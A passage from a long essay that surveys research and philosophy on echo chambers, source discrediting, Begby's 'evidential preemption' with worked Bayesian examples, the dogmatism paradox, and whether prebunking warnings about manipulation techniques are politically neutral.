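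Limbaugh's influence on his audience's beliefs also had limits. In 1996, some of his attacks on the Republican candidate Pat Buchanan, whom many listeners admired, backfired. *Talking politics*, a dissertation about his programme, found no evidence that his comments on that year's leading candidates influenced listeners. Listeners were also more likely than non-listeners to say that most people can be trusted (60% compared with 48%). Nguyen worries that members of an echo chamber may come to trust their leaders almost without limit, but these listeners don't seem to have gone that far. The evidence fits the more modest claim that Limbaugh helped them hear opposing views without being persuaded. Jamieson and Cappella found signs of a similar effect on the other side, among people who watched CNN or listened to National Public Radio.

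### What happens when someone discredits a source

Limbaugh's show mixed rebuttals, jokes, news and attacks on journalists, so a survey of his audience cannot isolate the effect of the attacks. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia and elsewhere have tested the effect of discrediting a source separately. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) report two experiments, with a total of 1,223 Americans, in which they warned people in advance about text written by AI.

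In the first, some participants read a short passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and can produce falsehoods. They then read a one-sided article, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Afterwards they rated seven statements about the theory and answered questions about their trust in AI. The warned participants trusted AI-generated information less than the unwarned ones, but the article's influence on the two groups did not differ significantly (p = .60). Attributing the article to ChatGPT rather than an unknown human also made no significant difference.

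In the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a longer warning added that AI can invent experts and statistics, and a new article contained such inventions. Trust in AI fell again. Warned participants relied on the article slightly less this time, but the difference could be due to chance (d = 0.25, p = .07). Telling people afterwards that the article was misleading had a significant effect (d = 0.36), but it did not differ significantly from the effect of the warning. Only people who received both the warning and the correction held views that did not differ significantly from those of people who had never seen the article. The first experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people can distrust a source and still accept its arguments, though the warning in the second may have had a small effect.

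Spearing and colleagues treat agreement with statements such as "Reducing taxes for corporations and higher-income earners would ultimately benefit all of society" as reliance on misinformation, but a person can hold this contested policy view without believing any invented statistic. If the warning had worked, it would have made participants less sympathetic to one side of a political debate, and this would have counted as protection. Besides correcting errors, the correction listed criticisms of the theory, for instance that it mostly benefits the wealthy, so some of its effect may have been ordinary persuasion. No participant read an accurate article by an AI after the warning, so it is unclear whether the warning would have made people reject that too.

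Discrediting a source after people have heard its claim has worked better. In *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (2024), Ecker, Prike and colleagues gave 292 people invented news stories. In one story, a researcher said that a blood pressure drug relieves menopause symptoms. In one version, a gynaecologist then revealed that the drug's manufacturer had paid the researcher. In another, the gynaecologist said that the claim was false. The table shows how much people relied on such claims, on a scale from 0 to 10, when they answered questions about the stories.

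| Version of the story | Reliance on the claim |
|---|---|
| Without the false claim | 4.11 |
| False claim, unchallenged | 6.87 |
| False claim, source discredited | 5.17 |
| False claim, corrected | 4.62 |
| False claim, source discredited and claim corrected | 4.17 |

Discrediting the source removed about three fifths of the claim's influence, while correcting the claim removed about four fifths. The first figure may overstate the effect of discrediting the source, because the discrediting statements also told readers to disregard the information.

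In a second experiment, with 564 people, Ecker and colleagues also asked whether readers would believe new claims from the same source. Belief in a person's new claims averaged 4.10 out of 10 when readers had heard that the person had a history of false statements, compared with 5.86 when nobody had criticised the person. No one had disputed the new claims themselves. Distrusting the source is sensible if the accusation is true, but the accusations and the stories were both fictional, and readers lowered their trust without learning who was making the accusations.

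The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to show that discrediting works only after the fact. Ecker and colleagues accused a particular person or publication of a particular fault, whereas Spearing and colleagues warned about AI in general. The stories also gave readers little evidence beyond the source's word, while the first article on economics gave arguments readers could consider for themselves. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants may have grown more sceptical of AI but known too little economics to find the flaws in the arguments.

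If discrediting a source works best when people have to take its word, echo chambers have many opportunities to use this tactic. Nguyen points out that hardly anyone can personally check the evidence for climate change, and even a climatologist has to trust statisticians, chemists and programmers. Members of an echo chamber also hear accusations against outside sources for years, from people they like, and no experiment has come close to reproducing that.

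### In defence of echo chambers

Some philosophers think that echo chambers get too much of the blame. Neil Levy (2021), in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, argues that we all live in them, because we all have to decide whom to trust and we reasonably favour people who seem competent and share our values. Levy also doesn't think that social media created the problem, and cites research that found no rise in belief in conspiracy theories in the United States over the past hundred years. On this view, the problem is bad evidence. People who defer to frauds form false beliefs by the same method that gives people who defer to real experts mostly true ones.

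Levy also finds a contradiction in the usual criticism. Critics say that members ignore outsiders because they expected them to disagree, and that members grow more and more confident as other members agree with them. But they expected that agreement too, so it should carry just as little weight. This is a good argument against the idea that confidence inside a group will spiral upwards for ever, provided that people weigh evidence consistently. It applies only partly to Nguyen's mechanism. A devoted follower who was sure that outsiders would deny the ghosts learns little when they do, but a new recruit may still be impressed. (Whether it can be rational to discount an objection because one expected it is a separate question.)

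Nguyen and Levy agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both blame people's surroundings more than the people themselves. Nguyen describes a teenager who grows up in an echo chamber, looks for new sources and checks their credentials, but still goes wrong because everything the teenager knows about credentials came from inside the chamber. The two philosophers differ mainly about the remedy. Levy wants to improve the evidence that reaches people, whereas Nguyen thinks members will reject better evidence until they trust somebody outside the chamber. Levy comes close to conceding this by admitting that ordinary people cannot tell which experts are genuine once a warning has discredited the rival experts, and by calling for more trust in scientific institutions that deserve it.

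Others go further and argue that some echo chambers are good for their members. *What's so bad about echo chambers?* (2023) reports Jennifer Lackey's argument that someone who learns about climate change from a reputable scientist gains nothing by also consulting a climate change denier, and risks being misled. Nguyen accepts that it can be right to distrust most people. An opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have done well to assume that most people were corrupt and untrustworthy. Nguyen objects to echo chambers because they discredit outsiders just for being outsiders, however reliable they are.

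*What's so bad about echo chambers?* replies to Lackey that a group harms its members by shielding them from criticism, even if its beliefs are true, because they never develop reasons that can withstand a challenge. McGuire said much the same about people who hold cultural truisms. The reply is convincing for groups that exclude objections or merely ridicule them. It is weaker for a group that teaches its members the best objections along with sound answers, since they would get the practice McGuire thought they needed, but such a group would hardly be an echo chamber.

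People do sometimes leave echo chambers. Derek Black, the child of a neo-Nazi, became a star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. At university almost everyone shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Over several years, Black came to trust Stevenson, gave up white nationalism and rebuilt a view of the world from sources the movement had dismissed. Nguyen considers the friendship the turning point. This is only one case, but it fits the mechanism. When a movement warns its members to expect hostility, students who shun them add to its credibility, and a student who invites them to dinner reduces it.

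## When is it rational to discount an argument one was warned about?

A child who grows up in a movement like the one Derek Black left hears its warnings from parents and family friends. These people also taught the child to read and cross the road, so the child has good reason to believe them. Endre Begby, the philosopher who coined the term "evidential preemption", argues that when someone we have good reason to trust tells us that others will disagree, it can be rational to give that disagreement less weight, even if the person we trusted was wrong. If he is right, dismissing an objection because of a warning is not necessarily a sign of poor reasoning, and we need some other way to tell good warnings from bad.

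### Begby's argument

Begby's typical warning has the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, quotes one of Begby's examples, from the American pundit Bill O'Reilly. In 2015, O'Reilly said that wages had fallen under President Obama. He predicted that Obama would blame an inherited recession, but said the real causes were machines replacing people and the high cost of doing business. He gave no evidence against the recession explanation. His audience learned only that they would hear it and that O'Reilly, who already knew about it, believed something else.

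In what Begby calls preemption by neutralization, the speaker mentions q without refuting or even denying it, and hearers assume the speaker has already taken it into account. In preemption by source discrediting, the speaker also gives hearers a reason to distrust whoever will say q, for instance that a company pays them to say it.

Begby (2021) argues in *Evidential Preemption* that if it is rational to take someone's word for a claim, it is also rational to accept their warning about evidence against it, unless you have a separate reason to doubt the warning. Suppose a pharmacist tells you that a medicine is safe, and adds that you may read about a study linking it to heart attacks, but that the study is misleading. If you are right to believe the pharmacist about the medicine's safety, you must also be right to assume that the pharmacist has seen a fair sample of the evidence and judged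 it properly, and the warning about the study is part of that same judgement.

The argument is convincing when the warning is about the evidence itself, since a pharmacist who knows the medicine probably knows the study too. It is weaker when the warning discredits the source, for example by claiming that newspapers invent such stories to sell copies. The pharmacist may be an excellent judge of medicines but a poor judge of journalists, so your trust in them doesn't automatically extend to that claim.

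Begby recognises that manipulators can exploit preemption, and he calls this epistemic grooming. Someone who has won your trust can settle in advance how you will treat evidence you haven't seen yet, including evidence that you were wrong to trust them. But Begby does not think preemption is always sinister. Nobody can assess all the evidence on a complicated question, and a knowledgeable person can help by pointing out which parts of it are likely to mislead. For example, when a bank tells customers that it will never phone to ask for their password, they should distrust any caller who does, however convincing.

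### What a warning does to the probabilities

Begby also puts the argument in terms of probability. He reasons that the more we expect a piece of evidence, the less it can change our minds, so a speaker can weaken an objection by leading us to expect it.

A factory discharges waste water into a river, and you think there is a 0.7 probability that the discharge is harmless to fish. Call this hypothesis H. The local anglers' club may complain that the discharge is killing fish. Call the complaint E. You think the club would complain with probability 0.2 if the discharge were harmless and 0.8 if it were harmful. If the club does complain, Bayes' theorem gives your new credence in H:

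P(H given E) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

So the complaint should change your mind. But suppose that a friend you trust had told you beforehand: "The anglers will say it's killing the fish, but they'd say that anyway. They complain about nearly every factory." You believe this and raise the probability of a complaint about a harmless discharge from 0.2 to 0.75. When the complaint comes, the calculation is now

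P(H given E) = (0.7 × 0.75) / (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.525 / 0.765 ≈ 0.69

and your view hardly changes.

| | Chance of a complaint if harmless | Chance of a complaint if harmful | Credence in H after a complaint | Credence in H if the club says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Warning believed | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Without the friend's warning, a complaint was four times as likely if the discharge was harmful as if it was harmless. With the warning, a complaint is almost as likely either way, so it is almost no evidence of harm, even though the friend said nothing about fish.

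Both calculations are correct, but the second gives you the right confidence only if the friend is right about the club. Suppose there are 1,000 factories like this one, 700 of them harmless and 300 harmful. If the friend is right, the club complains about 525 of the harmless ones and 240 of the harmful ones. Of the factories it complains about, 69% are harmless, as you believe. If the friend is wrong and your original figures were accurate, the club complains about only 140 harmless factories and the same 240 harmful ones. Most of its complaints are then justified, but you still think each one is probably mistaken.

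The same reasoning can protect you from a nuisance or make you miss a poisoned river, depending on how often the club complains about harmless factories, which you could look up. If you only half believed the friend, you would put the chance of a complaint about a harmless discharge midway between 0.2 and 0.75, and a complaint would lower your credence to about 0.58. It makes sense to discount an objection only as far as you have reason to believe the warning.

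Begby accepts that people can reason well and still end up with false, even ugly, beliefs. In *Prejudice*, a review of Begby's book of the same name, McKenna describes Begby's example of a boy called Jonny, who sees mostly boys in his maths class and hears from his teachers that boys are better at maths. Jonny may be justified in believing them, and if they also warn him about people who will say otherwise, he may be justified in discounting those people too. McKenna replies that we can judge a belief by more than whether it fits the available evidence. If a society has forgotten a genocide it committed, its members' false beliefs about the past may fit all the evidence they have, but those beliefs are still open to criticism. This seems right, so calling someone rational is fairly weak praise if they have trusted the wrong people.

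### Does the warning itself do any work?

In the river example, the words "they'd say that anyway" matter much more than the prediction. Suppose your friend had said only that the club was going to complain about this factory. You would have been nearly certain that the complaint was coming, but you would have had no reason to think that the club complains about harmless factories. Your credence should have dropped to 0.37 as soon as your friend told you, and the complaint itself would have changed nothing. Evidence you expect still counts, but you should count it when you learn that it is coming.

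Butzer's main objection to Begby is that a warning reveals that other people disagree with the speaker, and this disagreement is evidence against the speaker. For example, if a stranger on the street tells you that it is two o'clock but that other people may say four, you should trust the stranger less than if they had just told you the time.

Begby had anticipated cases like this. He thinks that preemption works best on subjects where people already expect opponents to mislead them, such as politics, and nobody has an obvious motive to lie about the time. Butzer therefore moves to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had established a constitutional right to abortion:

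- A passer-by tells you that others will defend the decision but that it was wrong. You have no reason to think the passer-by knows much about it, so the warning gives you no reason to ignore the next person who disagrees.
- A professor of constitutional law says the same thing. You can now reasonably discount contrary opinions from people in a bar or on television, but you could have done so without the warning, because the professor knows more than they do.
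- The professor says that *other professors of constitutional law* will disagree. This should make you less confident at once, since you have just learned that the experts are divided.

Butzer concludes that a warning of this kind has no significant force of its own. When it seems to work, it is because hearers already trust the speaker more than the opponents. O'Reilly's fans would have dismissed Obama's explanation without the warning. But fans who trusted the broadcaster Sean Hannity more than O'Reilly would not have dismissed Hannity's disagreement just because O'Reilly had predicted it.

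Thomas Kelly makes a related objection in *Can prejudiced beliefs be rational?* (2024), which Butzer discusses. In his example, two equally qualified experts, Smith and Jones, disagree, and each is ready to warn you about the other. You toss a coin to decide whom to see first. If preemption worked as Begby says, you would believe whichever expert the coin picked, and you would know you would have believed the opposite if it had landed the other way. Kelly considers this close to a proof that Begby's account is wrong.

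The objection draws on what Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, calls the commutativity of evidence. If what you should believe depends on your total evidence, the order in which you got it should make no difference. Begby doubts that this holds for evidence about other evidence, such as a claim that a witness is unreliable, though he calls his doubt "hardly more than a hunch". Butzer thinks the dispute about order is a distraction, since a speaker can just as well wait until an opponent has spoken and then say, "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?"

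The river example supports Butzer. If you hear the complaint first, your credence falls to 0.37. If your friend then persuades you that the club complains about nearly every factory, it should rise to 0.69, the same as if the warning had come first. Preemption can therefore be rational without breaking Kelly's principle. The coin toss still shows that speaking first should not give either expert an advantage. If Smith and Jones are equally credible and each says that the other would disagree regardless of the facts, you have no reason to believe one over the other. In practice, though, an expert who speaks first may persuade you never to visit the other, and then you will not have all the evidence.

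Begby agrees with Kelly about the coin toss, and also agrees that a warning adds nothing if you already know which expert is better. But he defends preemption in a third case, where you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones. If you had met Jones without a warning, Jones would have seemed sincere and credible, and you might have had to become less confident. Because Smith has warned you that Jones is unreliable, you don't have to. Butzer answers that Smith has also told you that a seemingly credible person disagrees. The effect on your confidence may be small if Smith is a known expert, but you should take it into account immediately, so the warning only changes when you adjust your confidence.

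Who is right depends on what Smith says. If Smith says only "Jones will tell you q", Butzer is right. If Smith says that Jones would tell you q whether or not it was true, and you have good reason to believe this, you have learned something new about Jones that can justify giving Jones less weight. But Smith is then discrediting a source, which is the form of preemption that Butzer deliberately left aside. Begby's best case therefore shows that information about a source's reliability is useful, which Butzer need not deny, but it does not vindicate the simple formula "others will say q, but I say p".

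Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, gives reasons that support both sides. If you believe a book contains compelling evidence against your view, you should give up the view even if you never open the book. This is essentially Butzer's point. But suppose you read in one newspaper that Arsenal won last night, and somebody then searches all the others until they find one that contradicts it. You can reasonably go on believing that Arsenal won, because a search for a contradicting report will usually turn up a mistaken one. A warning that somebody had chosen the report this way would be a good reason to discount it.

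### Opponents who are always wrong

Even without a warning, people may think they have seen for themselves that their opponents are unreliable. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, considers people who disagree with us on dozens of questions, such as gun control, abortion and immigration. He argues that if we have good reasons for our own views, we also have some reason to think that these people are worse than chance at finding the truth. Their opposition on a new question should therefore make us slightly more confident. Begby calls them "anti-peers". He regrets the effect on public debate, but thinks that keeping to people who share our outlook may be our best defence in a society where many speakers do want to deceive us.

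The difficulty is that we judge our opponents' record by our own beliefs. If we disagreed with a group on ten questions and it was right about seven, we would still score it zero out of ten, the same as a group that was wrong every time. Begby replies that we have only our own beliefs to start from, and he assumes that the people he describes start with justified ones. That may excuse them, but it does not help them discover that they are mistaken. A better test would use questions that later events settled to both sides' satisfaction. For example, the anglers' record should come from independent tests of the factories, not from the owners' opinion of the anglers.

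### When an objection seems to confirm the belief

Followers of Nguyen's cult leader became more confident when outsiders attacked them, because the leader had predicted the attack. This is consistent with probability theory only if they would have become less confident had no attack come. The principle is called conservation of expected evidence: your current credence must equal the average of the credences you might have after looking at the evidence, weighted by how likely you think each outcome is. In the river example without a warning, there was a 0.38 chance that your credence would fall to 0.37 and a 0.62 chance that it would rise to 0.90. The weighted average is 0.70, the credence you started with.

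A predicted objection can therefore raise your confidence only if its absence would have lowered it. Suppose you think the anglers are more likely to complain about a harmless discharge (0.9) than about a harmful one (0.8), perhaps because the owners of harmful factories sometimes buy their silence. A complaint would then raise your credence from 0.70 to about 0.72, while silence from the club would lower it to about 0.54. The more certain you are that an objection will come, the less its arrival can raise your confidence and the more its absence should lower it.

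Cult members could apply this test to themselves. If hostile newspaper articles count in the leader's favour, then a friendly article, or a year without hostile ones, should count against the leader. Anyone who would take praise, silence and attack all as signs that the leader is right is not treating any of them as evidence. Likewise, if disagreement from Begby's anti-peers makes us more confident that we are right, their agreement should make us less confident.

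Not everyone accepts the principle. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* criticises the philosopher for arguing that it can be rational to predict which way your own beliefs will move, in politics for instance. Begby sees less conflict between such predictions and the principle. Someone who believes a claim will expect most new evidence to support it, but can still be uncertain whether it will. In the unwarned river case, for example, your credence was more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would have been larger. You can therefore expect to become more confident without violating the principle, as long as you are also open to evidence against your belief.

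### Testimony and arguments

So far, the evidence has been the club's complaint, which matters because anglers do not usually report dead fish unless there are some. If the club would complain anyway, its complaint is weak evidence. But suppose the club also publishes where it found too little oxygen in the water, and you own a meter. If your own readings confirm the club's, it no longer matters why the club complained, because its motives don't affect how much oxygen is in the river.

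The club's habits may still affect which readings it publishes. It might have taken 50 and published only the five worst. A warning about this would give you reason to ask for the other 45 or take some readings elsewhere, but not to ignore the five you had confirmed.

With a purely philosophical argument, there may be nothing to check except the reasoning. For example, a rich person might well raise the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake whether or not the objection was sound. But readers have the whole argument in front of them, so the speaker's wealth gives them no reason to reject it. A warning about an argument can make us examine it more carefully, but it can't show us that a premise is false.

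Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, one of Socrates' companions. In Kelly's version of the story, Cebes is sure that the soul is not immortal, and Socrates offers an argument that it is. Cebes might reason that because the conclusion is false, the argument must contain a mistake, and look no further. Or his conviction might lead him to examine the argument unusually closely, until he finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses. Either way, he keeps his belief, and he would not have rejected the argument if he had started with an open mind. But if he has found a real mistake, his reason for rejecting the argument is as good as it would be if he had hoped the argument was right.

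People do often behave like the more careful Cebes, who looks for faults in an argument, rather than the careless one, who discounts it on hearing its conclusion. Kelly cites research in which people were better at spotting fallacies in arguments for conclusions they disbelieved. In studies of capital punishment, participants paid more attention to findings that contradicted their views, and the faults they found were mostly real. A warning may therefore improve someone's thinking if it gets them to look harder, but it may still leave them with a lopsided view because they have checked only one side's arguments for faults.

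### Kripke's paradox and the case for a closed mind

The careless Cebes's reasoning is hard to fault at first sight. The philosopher Saul Kripke turned it into a puzzle, the dogmatism paradox, which Gilbert Harman published in 1973:

1. I know that p is true.
2. Any evidence against a true claim is misleading.
3. I should ignore evidence that I know to be misleading.
4. So I should ignore any evidence against p.

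If this reasoning worked, knowing anything would entitle us to ignore evidence against it. Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. You may know today that any evidence against p would be misleading, but once you come across strong evidence against p, you may no longer know p, and so no longer know that the evidence is misleading.

This explains why you shouldn't ignore evidence once you have it, but not why you shouldn't avoid it beforehand, while you still know that p is true. You could refuse to meet anyone who disagrees, or take a pill that stops you from changing your mind. A dogmatist might say that it is better not to read a critical book, because it can't improve a belief that is already true and might spoil it. Salow replies that we should compare reading and not reading on the assumption that the choice makes a difference. If the book would change your mind, it must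 contain strong evidence against p, so you can't be confident that p is true or that changing your mind would be a mistake.

A warning can bring the paradox back. If you remember that a library closes at eight but a notice on the door says six, the notice should make you doubt your memory, as Harman would expect. But if a librarian has told you that the notice is out of date, you have a separate reason to ignore it, and rereading it doesn't weaken that reason. Ignoring the notice is sensible because you have good grounds to believe the librarian, but you should stop ignoring it if you arrive at seven and find the door locked. A warning can justify ignoring some evidence about a claim, provided that you stay open to evidence about the warning.

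Some warnings are also about the hearer's own limits. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce recalled a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend said that Peirce was no expert in economics, so a bad argument could easily deceive him. Kelly retells this as an example of dogmatism, and the friend's advice does sound absurd, but Fantl defends something quite close to it in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*.

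Fantl starts from Barack Obama's 2015 advice to students to argue with speakers they disagree with instead of keeping them away. The reasoning is that if you can find the flaw in an argument, you should point it out, and if you can't, the speaker may be right and you should listen. But Fantl thinks you can sometimes know an argument is misleading even when you can't find the flaw. Nearly everyone accepts this for trick proofs that 1 = 0 and for the ancient paradoxes that seem to show that nothing moves. Fantl extends it to some controversial questions in ethics, politics and religion.

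On Fantl's definition, you are open-minded towards an argument only if you are willing to become less confident after spending time on it, finding every step convincing and finding no flaw. But if you know that the conclusion is false, this means being willing to lose some confidence in the truth. Fantl concludes that in many ordinary situations you should not engage with such an argument open-mindedly. Often you should not engage with it closed-mindedly either, because pretending to listen is insincere and openly refusing to be persuaded can be disrespectful or useless. So there are some arguments you should not engage with at all.

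Fantl thinks knowledge survives some arguments we can't answer but not all, and that it survives best when we would probably have missed a flaw even if there was one. People who know little about statistics, for example, should expect to find a bad statistical argument convincing. They can keep their own belief if they have good grounds for it that they do understand. Failing to find a flaw is weak evidence that an argument is sound if you would have missed the flaw anyway, just as the complaint in the river example was weak evidence if the club would have made it anyway. But here you discount the argument because you lack expertise, so you don't need to think badly of anyone.

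The excuse therefore also becomes weaker as you learn more. Fantl advises academic writers to set out the opposing case fully, partly because this teaches readers the skills they need to judge the writer's own argument. If readers with those skills still can't find a flaw in the argument, it is harder for them to dismiss it and still know that it is wrong. A warning therefore helps people recognise a good objection if it explains the subject, but leaves them as dependent on the speaker as before if it only tells them to stay away.

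All of this advice is for people who *know* they are right, but people who only think they know will follow it just as readily. Fantl argues that the obviousness of a belief can sometimes give us knowledge, perhaps because it reflects a lifetime of experience. But a belief can also feel obvious because we have never heard anyone question it. The value of a yearly chest X-ray probably seemed obvious to many of McGuire's students for this reason. If a doctor had shown them a statistical case against it, most could not have judged the case and would have felt entitled to ignore it.

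## Are warnings about manipulation techniques neutral between viewpoints?

Anyone who warns people about a particular claim takes a position on it. A doctor who prebunks the arguments against yearly chest X-rays has decided that the X-rays are worth having. Technique-based prebunks seem to avoid this, because a lesson about scapegoating or false dichotomies doesn't have to mention any disputed claim. If that makes them neutral, a government or a company could show them to everyone without telling anyone what to believe.

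### The case for neutrality

PERIL, an extremism research lab at American University, summarizes its work in *Prebunking Against Online Hate*. It describes prebunking as teaching people to spot manipulation tactics, "not what to think", and calls its work nonpartisan for that reason. In *Empowering Audiences Through 'Prebunking'*, Petersen (2024) sees a related advantage over fact-checking. Fact-checkers have to rule on one story after another, whereas people who have learned general principles can judge new stories for themselves, which Petersen thinks avoids epistemological and normative challenges.

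The case for neutrality is strongest for mistakes in reasoning. A false dichotomy is a mistake whoever makes it, and someone who has learned to spot one can do so in the government's arguments as easily as in the opposition's. The videos that Roozenbeek, van der Linden, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues tested in 2022 also avoid real disputes. They refer to popular films such as *Star Wars* and *Anchorman*, according to *You Won't Believe This* (2024), a Pulitzer Center feature on the field.

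Supporters can also point out that the standard applies to respectable sources. In their consensus statement, van der Linden and colleagues judge a headline by whether it shows signs of manipulation, regardless of who published it, why, or whether anyone has fact-checked it. Their example of the doctor who died after a vaccination came from the *Chicago Tribune*. Biddlestone and colleagues add that outright falsehoods are less common than generally misleading content, and that the bigger problem is some truth combined with a manipulation technique. Readers who checked only whether each sentence was true would miss the manipulation. Prebunking also removes nothing from the internet, so it raises fewer worries about free expression than deleting or demoting posts.

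### Honest messages that use the same techniques

The philosopher Dan Williams attacked the idea in a review of van der Linden's book *Foolproof* for Boston Review. The book sums up the techniques of misinformation in the acronym DEPICT, for discrediting, emotion, polarisation, impersonation, conspiracy and trolling. Williams argues that reliable and important messages often use four of these:

- Mainstream outlets try to discredit extremist ones, and van der Linden's own book tries to discredit people who produce misinformation.
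- Few things play on the emotions more than Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech.
- The book defines polarisation as an attempt to move people "away from the political centre". Feminists, anti-racists and campaigners for indigenous rights have all done that.
- Some conspiracies are real, such as the one in which senior Catholic clergy covered up child abuse.

Williams argues that a claim's truth depends on how the world is, so nobody can tell from its style whether it is true. He does not defend impersonation or trolling, which are easier to condemn regardless of who does them.

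People can also mislead without using any visible technique. A writer who cherry-picks may report only real events, and readers never see the ones left out. In the Hear This Idea interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams gives the example of "enhanced interrogation", a less emotional term than "torture" but a more misleading one. He adds that people often accuse activists and marginalised groups of being emotional in order to dismiss them as hysterical. A video warning about emotional language could give viewers a respectable-sounding reason to do the same.

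The choice of techniques can favour one side even if nobody intends it. A campaign that warns about emotional language but not about euphemism will make people more suspicious of protesters than of press officers. The choice of examples matters too. PERIL's researchers monitor hateful narratives, such as antisemitic conspiracy theories, and then prebunk them. Deciding which narratives are hateful requires a moral judgement as well as a theory of manipulation. Few people would want a lesson to be neutral about antisemitism, but the decision would be much harder for a slogan about immigration.

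### Techniques as clues

Supporters of these warnings can treat a technique as a clue that a message is false, without claiming that it is proof. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a review of research on health misinformation in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional arguments and rhetoric in misinformation than in factual information.

In a December 2023 debate with van der Linden, Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist at Cornell University, discussed the *New York Times* front page of 24 May 2020, which was filled with the names of people who had died of COVID-19. The headline called the nearly 100,000 American deaths "an incalculable loss". Pennycook said that the headline was true and that some readers had probably cried, but that someone sceptical about COVID-19 might still see it as manipulative. According to the Pulitzer Center, van der Linden replied that the concern is valid but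 that people judge more accurately as they learn several markers of misinformation. He also said that readers would be right to find an alarmist, emotional headline a little less credible, even in a reputable newspaper.

Learning several markers should help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 stories in a feed are true, and that 60% of false stories and 30% of true ones use strongly emotional language. Then 30 false stories and 285 true ones are emotional, so about 90% of the emotional stories are true. Suppose two more markers appear at the same rates, independently of each other and of emotional language. About 11 false stories and 26 true ones have all three markers. Suspicion of those stories is more justified, but about 70% of them are still true.

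Van der Linden's point about reputable newspapers is harder to accept. Williams notes in the interview that the evidence for such markers often comes from comparing fake news sites with outlets like the *New York Times*. That comparison can help a reader who doesn't know which kind of outlet a story came from, but it doesn't show whether the *Times*'s emotional headlines are less accurate than its calm ones, which a *Times* reader needs to know.

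The same figures show how a warning can be unfair to one side without mentioning its position. Suppose that campaigners and officials each publish 475 of the 950 true stories, and that campaigners use emotional language in half of theirs and officials in a tenth. Readers who distrust all emotional stories will distrust about 238 true stories from the campaigners and 48 from the officials, even though both sides were equally truthful.

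Van der Linden and Roozenbeek have also answered critics who see misinformation as only a symptom of deeper social problems, a view close to one Williams holds. In *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) argue that misinformation and these problems each contribute to the other. If they are right, there is more reason to fight misinformation, but the techniques on any particular list may still be poor signs of it.

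### A pamphlet about sugar

Moral campaigns are a hard case for technique-based warnings, because campaigners often try to stir people's emotions. In 1776, Granville Sharp warned that God would punish Britain for slavery. In 1791, William Fox published a pamphlet urging the British to give up sugar from the slave plantations of the West Indies. He told readers that with every pound of sugar they were in effect consuming two ounces of human flesh. Josiah Wedgwood's pottery made medallions of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Abolitionists also distributed a print of the slave ship *Brookes*, showing hundreds of people packed in rows.

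A reader who had learned to distrust fear, pity and vivid images would have found reason to distrust all of these. Yet the print, if anything, understated the crowding, since the *Brookes* had carried more people on an earlier voyage than it showed. Fox's image, though not literally true, conveyed a real connection between sugar and the deaths of the people who grew it. But when one defender of the slave trade proposed calling enslaved people "assistant planters", a lesson about emotional language would have given readers no reason to object.

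The planters and their allies also appealed to fear by predicting economic ruin and slave revolts, so a warning about such appeals would have counted against them too. But they could often rely on habit, because most of their readers had lived with slavery all their lives. The abolitionists first had to make people notice what they were buying. A warning against emotional appeals is likely to hinder people who want to change an accepted practice more than people who want to keep it, at least when the harm is hard to see.

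### Counting strategies in 214,646 claims

How well a technique indicates that a message is false depends on how often it appears in both true and false messages. The largest count of techniques so far covers mostly false messages. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, published in October 2026, Tong Guo and colleagues analysed 214,646 claims in 51 languages that 236 organisations had fact-checked between January 2019 and April 2024. The language model GPT-4o listed up to five persuasion tactics for each claim. Two researchers then consolidated about 28,000 different descriptions of these tactics into 48 strategies, which the team sorted into 13 groups.

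The model detected emotional appeals in 65% of the claims, appeals to authority in 50%, appeals to fear in 30% and vivid imagery in 11%. Conspiracy theories appeared in 5.5%, and tended to occur with fear and with fabricated or unverified information. This held in each of the 15 languages with the most claims.

These percentages describe fact-checked claims, but they don't show how false claims differ from true ones. Fact-checkers had rated 76.3% of the claims false, 19.4% unclear and only 4.3% true. Guo and colleagues give the frequencies for all claims together, and their main text has no separate figures for the roughly 9,200 true ones. If emotional appeals also appeared in 65% of true claims, finding one would not help identify a false claim. Even the true claims would be an imperfect comparison, because fact-checkers tend to choose claims that somebody has reason to doubt. A random sample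 of accurate news, speeches and campaign literature would be fairer.

The list also mixes two kinds of strategy. Readers can recognise some, such as emotional appeals and vivid images, from the wording alone, but honest people use these too. Others are faults by definition. Guo and colleagues define cherry-picking as selecting supportive evidence while ignoring relevant evidence against it, and false attribution as citing a reputable source to support something false or misleading. Warnings about these faults are neutral in principle, because they are wrong whichever side commits them. But readers can't detect them without knowing what the other evidence shows or whether the claim is true. The same problem affects classic examples of bad reasoning, such as scapegoating. Blaming tobacco companies for lung cancer looks much like scapegoating to someone who doesn't know what causes the disease.

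Styles also differ between places and media. GPT-4o found emotional appeals in 80% of the Arabic claims but only 49% of the German ones. Emotional strategies were somewhat more common in claims from social media than in other claims, while strategies such as exaggeration and misleading statistics were somewhat less common. These differences may partly reflect what fact-checkers in each country choose to check. If true messages differ in the same way, a warning about emotion will lower trust in Arabic posts more than in German ones, and a warning about statistics will lower trust in longer articles more than in social media posts.

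### A reminder that persuasion is not proof of falsehood

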